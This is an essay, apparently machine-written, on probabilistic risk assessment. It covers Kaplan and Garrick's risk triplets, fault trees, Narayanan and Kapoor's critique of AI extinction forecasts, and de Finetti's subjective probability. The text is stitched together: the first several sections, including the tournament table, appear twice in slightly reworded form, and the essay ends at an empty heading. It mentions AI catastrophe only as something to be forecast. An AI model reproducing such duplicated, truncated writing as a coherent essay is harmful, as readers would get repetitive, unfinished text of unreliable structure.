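# Whether every probabilistic risk model ultimately rests on expert judgment

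## What a risk model contains and what is in dispute

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Analysts break the event into smaller ones, estimate each one, and combine the results. The nuclear industry has worked this way since the 1970s, and aerospace and chemical engineers use similar methods. Researchers have recently begun to apply these methods to catastrophes that advanced AI systems might cause. The methods produce a risk model, which is a list of scenarios with a rule for combining their probabilities and harms into an overall estimate.

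Some numbers in such a model are counted inputs, taken from recorded events or measurements, such as how often pumps of a certain make have failed to start. Others are judged inputs, which someone supplies from their own assessment because there is no count or tested theory to consult. Some risk analysts hold that every probability in a risk assessment, including those for reactors and asteroids, is a degree of belief, meaning the confidence a person has given what they know. Critics of AI catastrophe estimates answer that those estimates lack the data and theory behind other risk figures. Whether the two positions contradict each other depends on what "rests on judgment" means.

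The answer matters because governments have started to ask for assessments of AI risk. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks. Yet the rules largely leave the method open, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. The events in a model of AI catastrophe have not happened, so nobody can check it against past records the way an actuary can check a flood model. Risk modelers often turn to experts for the missing numbers. If reactor models depend on judgment just as heavily, this reliance on experts is a weaker objection to AI risk models than it looks.

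### Three questions and a set of triplets

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

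R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* calls this a working definition used particularly by the nuclear power industry and its American regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and a certainty of one death both give one expected death, but few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick instead order the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. The running total gives the probability of at least that much damage at each level, and plotting it produces a risk curve.

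A risk curve alone does not show how sure the analyst is of it, so they separate two ideas that are both called "probability". Frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials, actual or imagined, such as the number of accidents if the same plant ran for millions of years. Probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief. Since nobody has run the plant for millions of years, the analyst does not know the frequency φᵢ of scenario i and instead assigns probabilities to its possible values. The single number pᵢ becomes a distribution pᵢ(φᵢ), and the single risk curve becomes a family of curves. The analyst can then say, for example, "we are 90% confident that damage of this size or worse occurs no more than once in 10,000 years". That sentence contains both a claim about the world (how often) and a claim about the analyst's knowledge (how sure), which a reader cannot tell apart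 in a bare "10% risk".

The list of scenarios is also disputed. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American study of accident risk at commercial reactors, objected that the real list is infinite and any written list is finite, so the dangerous scenario may be one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line N+1 for "other" scenarios and estimating its frequency as they would for any line. They note that the analyst always has one piece of evidence about it, namely that no such scenario has occurred yet, or it would already be on the list. Forty years without an unforeseen accident is strong evidence against a frequency of one a year, but it barely helps distinguish one in 10,000 years from one in a million, because forty quiet years are almost equally likely at both frequencies. In that range, the figure for "other" depends mostly on what the analyst believed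 beforehand.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to fill in the middle column of the triplets. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor core, and branches forward in time. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and each path ends in an outcome. A fault tree works backward from the failure of a whole system (the "top event") to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur to cause the failure, and an OR gate joins faults that can each cause it alone.

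Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. The top event, "no backup cooling", requires both failures, so the gate is an AND. If the failures are independent, the probability is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the sequence "pipe breaks, both pumps fail" has a frequency of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 per year, or once in 10 million years. Analysts repeat this for every sequence, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, and add up the frequencies of sequences that lead to the same outcome.

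The figure of 1 in 100 can come directly from test records, but the assumption that the pumps fail independently needs separate support. If a dead power supply stops both pumps together 1 time in 1,000, both fail slightly more than 1 time in 1,000, about ten times the earlier figure, even though each pump still fails 1 time in 100. A log that gives only a total for each pump would look the same whether or not the failures were independent. The NRC says that analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once.

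The choice of a model's boundary can mislead in a similar way. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) gives the example of a system whose faults have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Duplicating the components lowers the calculated figure to 1 in a million. But if the analyst drew the boundary to exclude events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, those events now dominate, and the system is a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. According to the handbook, a system with a calculated failure probability like 10⁻¹⁶ will fail far more often than that, in some way the analyst did not consider.

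### The case against AI extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the critics' case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to using forecasts of AI extinction in public policy, where officials who act on a number owe the public an explanation of it. Their objection is empirical, so better evidence could in theory answer it. They largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. They also accept such forecasting as an academic activity and think it may help companies and other private decision makers. They then ask what grounds a forecaster could offer to persuade a sceptic, and they find only three kinds.

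An inductive estimate relies on past observations. For example, an insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to estimate a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that existential risk from AI has no reference class. They add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has a clearly correct reference class and the choice always comes down to the analyst's intuition. They describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents and geopolitical events to extinction from AI. In their view, the comparisons people have proposed for AI extinction (animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths) have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

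Reference classes for AI risk can be found, but the choice among them can change the estimate twelvefold. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried a number of candidate classes and got starting probabilities between 5% and 60% that artificial general intelligence would come to control the resources humans now control (a different outcome from extinction). He acknowledges that the exercise required subjective judgment calls.

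A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model of how the thing works. For example, the symmetry of a die gives each face a probability of 1 in 6 without a single roll. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction risks in general, including those from AI, lack such models. The one exception they name is asteroid impact, a purely physical system for which analysts can combine theory with thousands of observed small impacts. They also discuss efforts to model AI progress, such as estimates of the computation a human-level system would need, based on guesses about the computation in a human brain. They find those assumptions far more tenuous than the ones in asteroid work, and add that none of these efforts address the question of losing control.

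(Engineers use the same two words for something else. In the *Fault Tree Handbook* an event tree is "inductive" because the reasoning runs from a fault to its effects, and a fault tree is "deductive" because it runs from a failure back to its causes. Neither label tells a reader where the numbers came from.)

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses based on the forecaster's judgment. They argue that a forecaster still needs inductive or deductive grounds for the number, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from stating them. Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to persuade one another. Their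 estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the high end for the experts and the low end for the superforecasters differ by a factor of at least 100. That comparison favors their case, since the two medians differ by a factor of about eight, but this is still a large gap for people who had months to discuss their forecasts. The written rationales seem to me stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's case because, by their account, the forecasters used no quantitative models, especially for what happens once powerful AI exists.

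## What a risk model contains and what is in dispute

Probabilistic risk assessment is a family of methods for estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. Analysts break the event into smaller ones, estimate each one, and combine the results. The nuclear industry has worked this way since the 1970s, aerospace and chemical engineers use similar methods, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to catastrophes that advanced AI systems might cause. These methods produce a risk model, which is a list of scenarios with a rule for combining their probabilities and harms into an overall estimate.

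Some numbers in a risk model are counted inputs, taken from recorded events or measurements, such as how often pumps of a certain make have failed to start. Others are judged inputs, which someone estimates because there is no count or tested theory to consult. Some risk analysts hold that every probability in a risk assessment, including those for reactors and asteroids, is a degree of belief, meaning the confidence a person has given what they know. Critics of AI catastrophe estimates answer that these estimates lack the data and theory behind other risk figures. Whether the two positions contradict each other depends on what "rests on judgment" means.

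The answer matters because governments have started to ask for AI risk assessments. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that these rules largely leave the method open, and there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past records, as an actuary can with a flood model, because the events in it have not happened. The people who build such models often turn to experts for the missing numbers. If reactor models depend on judgment just as heavily, this reliance on experts is a weaker objection to AI risk models than it seems.

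### Three questions and a set of triplets

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from two consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set:

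R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* calls this a working definition used particularly by the nuclear power industry and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A 1-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and a certainty of one death both give one expected death, but few people would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick instead rank the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting from the worst. The running total at each level of damage is the probability of that much damage or more, and a plot of these totals is called a risk curve.

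They think the analyst must also state how sure he or she is of the curve, because someone will ask. To do this, they separate two ideas that are both called "probability". Frequency is how often something happens in repeated trials, actual or imagined, such as how often accidents would occur if the same plant ran for millions of years. Probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief. Since nobody has run the plant for millions of years, the analyst does not know the frequency φᵢ of scenario i, and so spreads belief over its possible values. The single number pᵢ becomes a distribution pᵢ(φᵢ), and the single risk curve becomes a family of curves. The analyst can then state, for example, 90% confidence that damage of a certain size or worse occurs no more than once in 10,000 years. This separates a claim about the world (how often) from a claim about the analyst's knowledge (how sure), which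 a reader cannot tell apart in a bare "10% risk".

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American study of accident risk at commercial reactors, objected that the possible scenarios are infinite and any written list is finite, so the dangerous scenario may be one that nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list of N scenarios, as line N+1, and estimating its frequency as they would for any listed scenario. They note that there is always one piece of evidence about this category: no such scenario has occurred yet, or it would already be on the list. Forty years without an unforeseen accident is strong evidence against a frequency of one a year, but it barely helps to distinguish one in 10,000 years from one in a million years, because forty quiet years are almost equally likely at either frequency. In that range, the estimate for "other"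 depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers calculate the probabilities in the triplets with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor core, and branches forward in time. At each branch a safety system works or fails, and each path ends in an outcome. A fault tree starts from the failure of a whole system (the "top event") and works back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur to cause the failure, and an OR gate joins faults that can each cause it alone.

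Suppose a plant has two backup pumps. Either can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. The top event, "no backup cooling", occurs only if both pumps fail, so an AND gate joins their failures. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the sequence "pipe breaks, both pumps fail" has a frequency of 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 per year, or once in 10 million years. Analysts repeat this for every sequence, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains, and add up the frequencies of the sequences that lead to the same outcome.

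The figure of 1 in 100 can come straight from test records, but the assumption that the pumps fail independently needs separate support. Suppose a dead power supply stops both pumps together 1 time in 1,000, while each pump still fails 1 time in 100 overall. Both pumps then fail together slightly more than 1 time in 1,000, about ten times as often as the 1 in 10,000 that independence implies. A log that gives only the total failures for each pump would look the same in both cases.

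A model's boundary can mislead in a similar way. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) gives the example of a system whose faults have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Duplicating the components lowers the calculated probability to 1 in a million. But if the analyst left events with a probability of 1 in 10,000 outside the boundary, those events now dominate, and the system is a hundred times more likely to fail than calculated. The handbook states that a system with a calculated failure probability like 10⁻¹⁶ will fail far more often than that, in some way the analyst did not consider.

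### The case against AI extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, set out the critics' side. They object to using forecasts of human extinction from AI in public policy, where officials who act on a number owe the public an explanation of it. They accept such forecasts as an academic activity and think they may help companies and other private decision makers. They also largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability. Their objection is empirical, so better evidence could in theory answer it. They find only three kinds of grounds that a forecaster could offer to persuade a sceptic: inductive, deductive and subjective.

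An inductive estimate relies on past observations. An insurer, for example, predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those drivers form the reference class, the past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to estimate a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor write that existential risk from AI has no reference class, but they add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", because no event has a clearly correct reference class and the choice always comes down to the analyst's intuition. They describe a spectrum that starts with coin tosses and runs through car accidents and geopolitical events to extinction from AI, which is further out than any of the others. They think that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, which people have proposed as comparisons, have no bearing on whether anyone will build superintelligent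 AI or lose control of it.

Candidate reference classes for AI risk exist, but the choice among them can change the starting estimate twelvefold. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) considers several and gives starting probabilities between 5% and 60% that artificial general intelligence would come to control the resources humans now control, which is a different outcome from extinction. Freitas Groff acknowledges that the exercise required subjective judgment calls.

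A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model of how the thing works. For example, the symmetry of a die gives each face a 1 in 6 chance without a single roll. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that extinction risks in general, including AI, lack such models. They name one exception, asteroid impact, where a purely physical system lets analysts combine theory with thousands of observed small impacts. They also discuss efforts to model AI progress, such as estimates, based on assumptions about the human brain, of how much computation a human-level system would need. They find those assumptions far more tenuous than the ones in asteroid work, and add that these efforts do not address loss of control.

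(Engineers use the same two words for something else. In the *Fault Tree Handbook* an event tree is "inductive" because the reasoning runs from a fault to its effects, and a fault tree is "deductive" because it runs from a failure back to its causes. Neither label tells a reader where the numbers came from.)

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses based on the forecaster's judgment. They argue that a forecaster still needs inductive or deductive grounds for the number, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from stating them. Their main example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants, who included AI experts and "superforecasters" (specialists in forecasting), spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the probability that AI causes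 human extinction by 2100 were as follows.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the high end of the experts' estimates and the low end of the superforecasters' differ by a factor of at least 100. Comparing these extremes exaggerates the disagreement, since the two medians differ by a factor of about eight, but even that is a large gap for people who had months to discuss their forecasts. The written rationales are arguably stronger evidence against the estimates, because Narayanan and Kapoor read them as showing that the forecasters were not using quantitative models, especially for what happens once powerful AI exists.

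Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to challenge the idea that a good track record might stand in for an explanation, as it does in geopolitical forecasting. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%. F is better, but a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, two common rules for scoring forecasts against outcomes. So we cannot tell from a track record whether someone habitually turns one-in-a-million risks into 1% risks. The argument is weaker against bigger overestimates. By their own scaling for the logarithmic score, a floor of 10% would show up after about ten thousand forecasts, which is many but not absurd. This doesn't affect their other objection, that skill at predicting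 elections may not carry over to AI extinction at all.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a risk estimate "rests on judgment" could mean three different things, and people arguing about AI often switch between them.

The meaning claim is that every probability, whatever its source, expresses a degree of belief. George Apostolakis, a nuclear risk analyst, wrote in 1990, "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief" (quoted in Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014). The claim does not address how anyone arrived at the number, which can express a belief tightly constrained by ten thousand test results.

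The construction claim is that nobody can build a risk model without making some choices by judgment. Engineers acknowledge this openly in their literature. The *Fault Tree Handbook* states that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst finds most credible. Kaplan and Garrick estimate how often a turbine at one plant will trip, or shut down unexpectedly, partly from the record of similar plants, and somebody has to decide which plants are similar.

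The dominance claim is that judgment, rather than data or tested theory, mainly determines the size of a given estimate. Unlike the other two claims, it can be true of one estimate and false of another.

Car insurance is a case where only some of these claims hold. Suppose an insurer finds that 5,000 of the 100,000 drivers it covers in a city had an accident last year, and gives a new customer a 5% chance of one. That 5% can be the insurer's degree of belief about this customer, so the meaning claim holds. The insurer also chose to use data from the city rather than the country, and from last year rather than the last decade, so the construction claim holds. But Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice of past data might change such an estimate by, say, 20%, which would put it between 4% and 6%. Their figure is an illustration, not a study result. Still, nobody looking at those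 records in good faith would get 0.05% or 50%, so the dominance claim is false in this case.

The two camps disagree about less than it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for unique events, and they grant that intuition picks the reference class even for drivers. Their claim about AI extinction is that judgment dominates the estimates. A defender of those estimates who replies that reactor models also contain judgment has shown only that building a model requires judgment, which neither camp disputes. The defender would need to show that judgment moves reactor estimates by comparable amounts.

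The two pumps show how that is possible. If the plant has records of thousands of joint tests, the count shows how often both pumps fail together. If it has only a separate total for each pump, the same rate of 1 in 100 is compatible with a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 if the failures are independent, and of 1 in 100 if every failure has a shared cause. An engineer's view of shared causes then determines where the joint rate falls within that hundredfold range, even though every failure rate listed in the model comes from counts.

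## The claim that every probability is a degree of belief

The claim that every probability is a degree of belief is older than risk analysis. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian actuary and mathematician, wrote in the preface to the 1974 edition of his *Theory of Probability* that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST", and compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in phlogiston and witches. Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”* that de Finetti denied only that probabilities are properties of things, as masses and temperatures are. On his view, a probability describes a person's uncertainty, whatever its source. One example in the preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reprints with comments, is a table of digits that may be random or may be the 2001st to 3000th decimal digits of π. Someone who has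 to forecast the digits without computing π should give the same probabilities in both cases, even though the digits of π are not random.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, reached a similar position through decision theory. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he proved that if a person's choices among acts with uncertain outcomes satisfy certain consistency conditions, the person chooses as if they had one set of probabilities for the events and a numerical value, or utility, for each outcome. The probabilities come from the person's own preferences, so two people can satisfy every condition and have different probabilities.

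The idea suited risk analysts, who had to put numbers on accidents with few or no precedents. Apostolakis made the claim in *Science* in 1990. Engineers commonly separate aleatory uncertainty, the variation from one trial to the next, from epistemic uncertainty, the lack of knowledge. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, by Flage, Aven and colleagues, quotes a passage in which Apostolakis writes that there is only one kind of uncertainty, lack of knowledge about whether a statement is true. He regards distinctions between kinds as a convenience for studying complex phenomena.

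Kaplan and Garrick separate frequency from probability because they think that frequentists, who define probability by repeated trials, and subjectivists, who define it by belief, are each right about a different idea. They regard a frequency as objective and measurable, at least in concept. In their vocabulary every probability is a degree of belief by definition, so a frequentist could accept the whole scheme and object only to the choice of words. De Finetti is more radical, because he accepts recorded frequencies as facts but does not accept an objective chance behind them.

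### Betting prices and urns

A reader needs a common scale to know how one analyst's "30%" differs from another's "40%". Subjectivists have two ways to provide one.

The first is a bet on a ticket that pays $1 if event A happens and nothing otherwise. A person's probability for A is the price they consider fair for the ticket, so someone who gives A a 30% probability would pay 30 cents. They must also be willing to take the other side at the same odds, paying 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A does not happen. This second condition is needed because someone who thinks A is 90% likely would also be happy to buy the first ticket for 30 cents.

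The second way is to compare the event with a random draw. Kaplan and Garrick imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons, thoroughly mixed, from which someone draws blindfolded. They define "probability 0.632" as the confidence one has that the coupon will be numbered 632 or less. If you then say that your horse has a 0.632 probability of winning tomorrow, your listener knows how confident you are. The basket fixes the scale, like a standard weight in a bureau of standards, and the race itself does not need to be repeatable. Other writers use an urn with a known share of red balls instead.

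The betting definition is weak for catastrophes because the price someone will pay depends on what a dollar would be worth to them if the event happened, as well as on how likely they think it is. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing, however likely the buyer thinks extinction is, since nobody could collect. The urn avoids this problem if the person compares the two uncertainties directly, with no prize attached. But then there is no transaction to observe, so others have to take the person's word for the comparison.

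### The sure-loss argument

Betting prices also give a reason for degrees of belief to follow the ordinary rules of probability. De Finetti called a person's prices coherent if nobody can combine bets at those prices so that the person loses money whatever happens.

The simplest case concerns an event and its opposite. Suppose an analyst gives a 30% probability to a valve failing this year and an 80% probability to it not failing. By the betting definition, the analyst regards 30 cents and 80 cents as fair prices for the two tickets. If someone sells the analyst both for $1.10, the analyst loses 10 cents whether or not the valve fails, because exactly one ticket will pay $1. If the two prices added up to 90 cents, the other party would buy both tickets from the analyst, who would again lose 10 cents, so the analyst can avoid a certain loss only if the prices add up to $1.

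The same reasoning supports the rule for multiplying probabilities along the branches of an event tree. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% probability to a pipe breaking and a 20% probability to the pump failing if the pipe breaks. The probability of both should be 10% × 20%, or 2%, but the analyst says 5%. An opponent can then arrange three bets, each at a price the analyst regards as fair. The table gives the analyst's gain or loss in cents.

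| What the analyst does | Pipe holds | Pipe breaks, pump works | Pipe breaks, pump fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for 5¢ a ticket that pays $1 if the pipe breaks and the pump fails | −5 | −5 | +95 |
| Sells for 20¢ a ticket that pays $1 if the pump fails, with a refund if the pipe holds | 0 | +20 | −80 |
| Sells for 2¢ a ticket that pays 20¢ if the pipe breaks | +2 | −18 | −18 |
| Total | −3 | −3 | −3 |

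The analyst loses 3 cents in every case, which is the gap between the stated 5% and the coherent 2%.

The sure-loss test checks whether several probabilities are consistent with each other, but it constrains any one of them very little. An analyst who gives an accident a probability of 1 in a million and one who gives it 1 in 2 can both avoid a sure loss, as long as each adjusts their other probabilities to match. A six-step decomposition of AI catastrophe can therefore pass the test even if all six numbers are guesses.

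### How an unknown frequency comes back

Engineers talk about a pump's failure rate as a fact about the pump that they gradually learn through testing. If probabilities are only beliefs, it is unclear what they are estimating. De Finetti answered this with exchangeability. A person regards a series of yes-or-no events as exchangeable if the probability they give to any particular sequence depends only on how many times "yes" occurs. For three tests of a pump, this means giving the same probability to "fail, work, work" as to "work, work, fail".

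De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of such events as exchangeable must have probabilities of the following form, for some distribution F:

P(k of n) = ∫₀¹ C(n,k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(p)

The left side is the probability of exactly k failures in n tests. On the right, C(n,k) is the number of orders in which k failures can occur among n tests, and pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of each order if the tests are independent and each fails with chance p. The integral averages their product over the possible values of p, weighted by F. So a person who assumes only that order does not matter must reason as if the pump had a fixed but unknown chance of failure, with F as their degree of belief about it. The unknown p is also the long-run share of failures in the series.

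Suppose an engineer thinks that a pump has either a good design that fails 1 time in 100 or a bad one that fails 1 time in 10, and gives each a 50% probability. F then has half its weight at 0.01 and half at 0.1. The probability that the first test fails is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 5.5%. The probability that the first two both fail is 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.505%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the probability of a second failure after a first one, about 9.2%. This is higher than 5.5% because the first failure is evidence for the bad design. If the engineer had treated the tests as independent, each with a 5.5% probability of failure, no number of failures would have changed the forecast.

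Galavotti writes in *The notion of subjective probability* that exchangeability linked frequency to degree of belief, and that subjectivism gained credibility among statisticians only after de Finetti had made this link. De Finetti had the idea of exchangeability by 1930 and combined it with his account of belief in *La prévision* (1937).

Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency" has the same form. Their curve p(φ) over the unknown frequency φ plays the part of F, and they get the probability of heads on the next toss of a coin by averaging:

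P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

They point out that the curve determines the single number, but different curves can give the same number. Suppose two people both give heads a 50% probability. One has examined the coin and found it ordinary, so their curve is a spike at 0.5. The other knows only that the coin has either two heads or two tails and thinks these equally likely, so their curve has half its weight at 0 and half at 1. If the first toss comes up heads, the first person still gives heads a 50% probability on the next toss, but the second now gives it 100%.

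*Risk Analysis and Decision Theory*, by Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, matches the single probability to Savage's decision theory, and the probability of frequency to a later extension of it in which the decision maker has a prior over several possible chance mechanisms.

The theorem requires exchangeability, which is a judgment about the events. If a pump wears out with age, failures will bunch toward the end of the series, and an engineer who knows this should not treat all orders of the same results as equally probable. The series must also be able to continue indefinitely. If you draw both balls from an urn holding one red and one black, the order makes no difference to the probabilities, but the two draws can never both be red, and no choice of F reproduces that.

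The second condition is an obstacle for unique events. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recommends a plain probability for a "one shot" situation such as a mission to Mars, and keeps the probability of frequency for situations that repeat or that an analyst can at least imagine repeating. One could imagine many civilizations like ours developing advanced AI, and draw a probability curve over the share that meet catastrophe. The mathematics would be the same as for the pump, but F would then describe beliefs about an imaginary series in which only one trial could ever take place.

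### Frequencies and propensities as rivals

Frequentists deny that every probability is a degree of belief. They define an event's probability as the limit of the share of trials in which it occurs as the number of trials grows indefinitely. Singpurwalla (2008), in *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, attributes to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov the view that such a chance is objective and the same for everyone, although nobody can observe it. On this view, a pump would have a failure probability even if no one had an opinion about it. Singpurwalla says frequentist methods require hard data on the basic events and suit engineered systems such as airplanes and reactors. He thinks analysts should use subjective probabilities for terrorist attacks because they do not form a series of repeatable trials. A critic who adopted the frequentist definition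 could argue that reactor figures and AI figures differ in kind, but Narayanan and Kapoor say only that they differ in degree.

De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, attacks the definition of probability as a limiting frequency with an example about infant deaths. Take all the children born in a country, in order of birth, and record which of them die before their first birthday. Suppose medicine keeps improving and the death rate falls toward zero. The limiting frequency of death is then zero, but an insurance company that used zero as its probability this year would lose money. A frequentist might count only the children born in a single year, but there are finitely many of them, so they have no limiting frequency unless one adds infinitely many imaginary births. Or the frequentist might require the probability of death to be the same for every child. De Finetti thinks this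 requirement ruins the definition, because it relies on the probability of death for a single child, which the limit was supposed to define.

A frequentist can answer that the infinite series is an idealization, like a frictionless surface in mechanics, and that it describes real pumps well enough. This defense seems fair for thousands of similar tests under stable conditions, but it is of little use for an event that will happen at most once.

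Propensity theorists hold that a particular situation can have a real tendency to produce an outcome, so that one toss of one coin has an objective probability. De Finetti thought that none of the objective interpretations made sense, as Berkovitz notes in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*. The statistician David Spiegelhalter objects more mildly, in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, that propensities are practically impossible to verify, and gives as an example his own supposed tendency to have a heart attack in the next ten years. He exempts quantum physics, since events there may happen without a cause and with fixed probabilities. He also allows that it may be reasonable to speak of "the" probability for roulette wheels, large collections of gas molecules and the inheritance of genes. He excludes risk analysis and catastrophe models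 from these exceptions. A subjectivist about risk can therefore give up Apostolakis's "always" and still keep almost all of their position on reactors and AI.

Robert Winkler, a decision analyst whom Flage and colleagues also quote, argues that even frequencies involve subjectivity. Applying the frequency definition requires assumptions, such as that the trials are similar enough to count together, and Winkler regards these assumptions as ultimately subjective. He is right that they need judgment, but I don't think this establishes the meaning claim. A surveyor has to judge that a measuring tape has not stretched, but that doesn't make the length of a field a degree of belief. Winkler's argument supports only the construction claim, which a frequentist can accept.

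### Whether the same evidence must give the same number

Subjectivists also disagree among themselves, and this dispute matters more in practice. The physicist Edwin Jaynes held that a probability is subjective only in that it describes a state of knowledge, and that two reasoners with the same total background knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick quote him with approval and conclude that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. Kaplan later preferred the term "evidence-based" probability. He insisted that it contains no personality, mood or opinion, because the evidence determines the number through Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives.

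De Finetti holds that coherence is the only requirement logic imposes on probabilities, so two people can be coherent, share all their evidence and still disagree. Singpurwalla goes further and accepts that one person's probability can change without new information, simply because their psychological disposition has changed, which Kaplan would call a mistake.

The dispute is about where the first probabilities, or priors, come from. Bayes' theorem needs a prior to produce a revised probability, so it cannot supply the prior. Jaynes's side needs another rule that gives people with the same knowledge the same prior. An obvious candidate is to assign equal probabilities to all possibilities when you know nothing that favors one over another, but the result then depends on how you describe the possibilities.

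Suppose two engineers know only that a new valve's chance of failing on demand is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1. The first spreads belief evenly over that range. The second spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 gets the same weight as the range from 1 in 10 to 1. The first engineer then gives the valve a 50% probability of failing on its first use, and the second gives it about 11%. The first is 1% confident that the valve's chance of failure is below 1 in 100, while the second is 50% confident. Both sets of beliefs are coherent, and both engineers could claim to have added nothing to the evidence.

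Jaynes worked on rules for such cases, and his followers can say that a full account of what the engineers know about valves would favor one of the two scales. That may well be true of valves, which resemble other valves, but it is much harder to believe of something without close precedents. Jaynes's principle is also difficult to test, because nobody can write down all their background knowledge. When experts disagree, as the forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still did after months of discussion, a follower of Jaynes can always suspect that they had different information or that somebody reasoned badly, while a follower of de Finetti has no need to suspect either. I find de Finetti more convincing, at least until someone produces a rule for priors that works outside simple cases. If he is right, the evidence alone does not determine a risk figure, although a large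 body of data can bring estimates that start from different priors close together, as a later section explains.

### Measurement or argument

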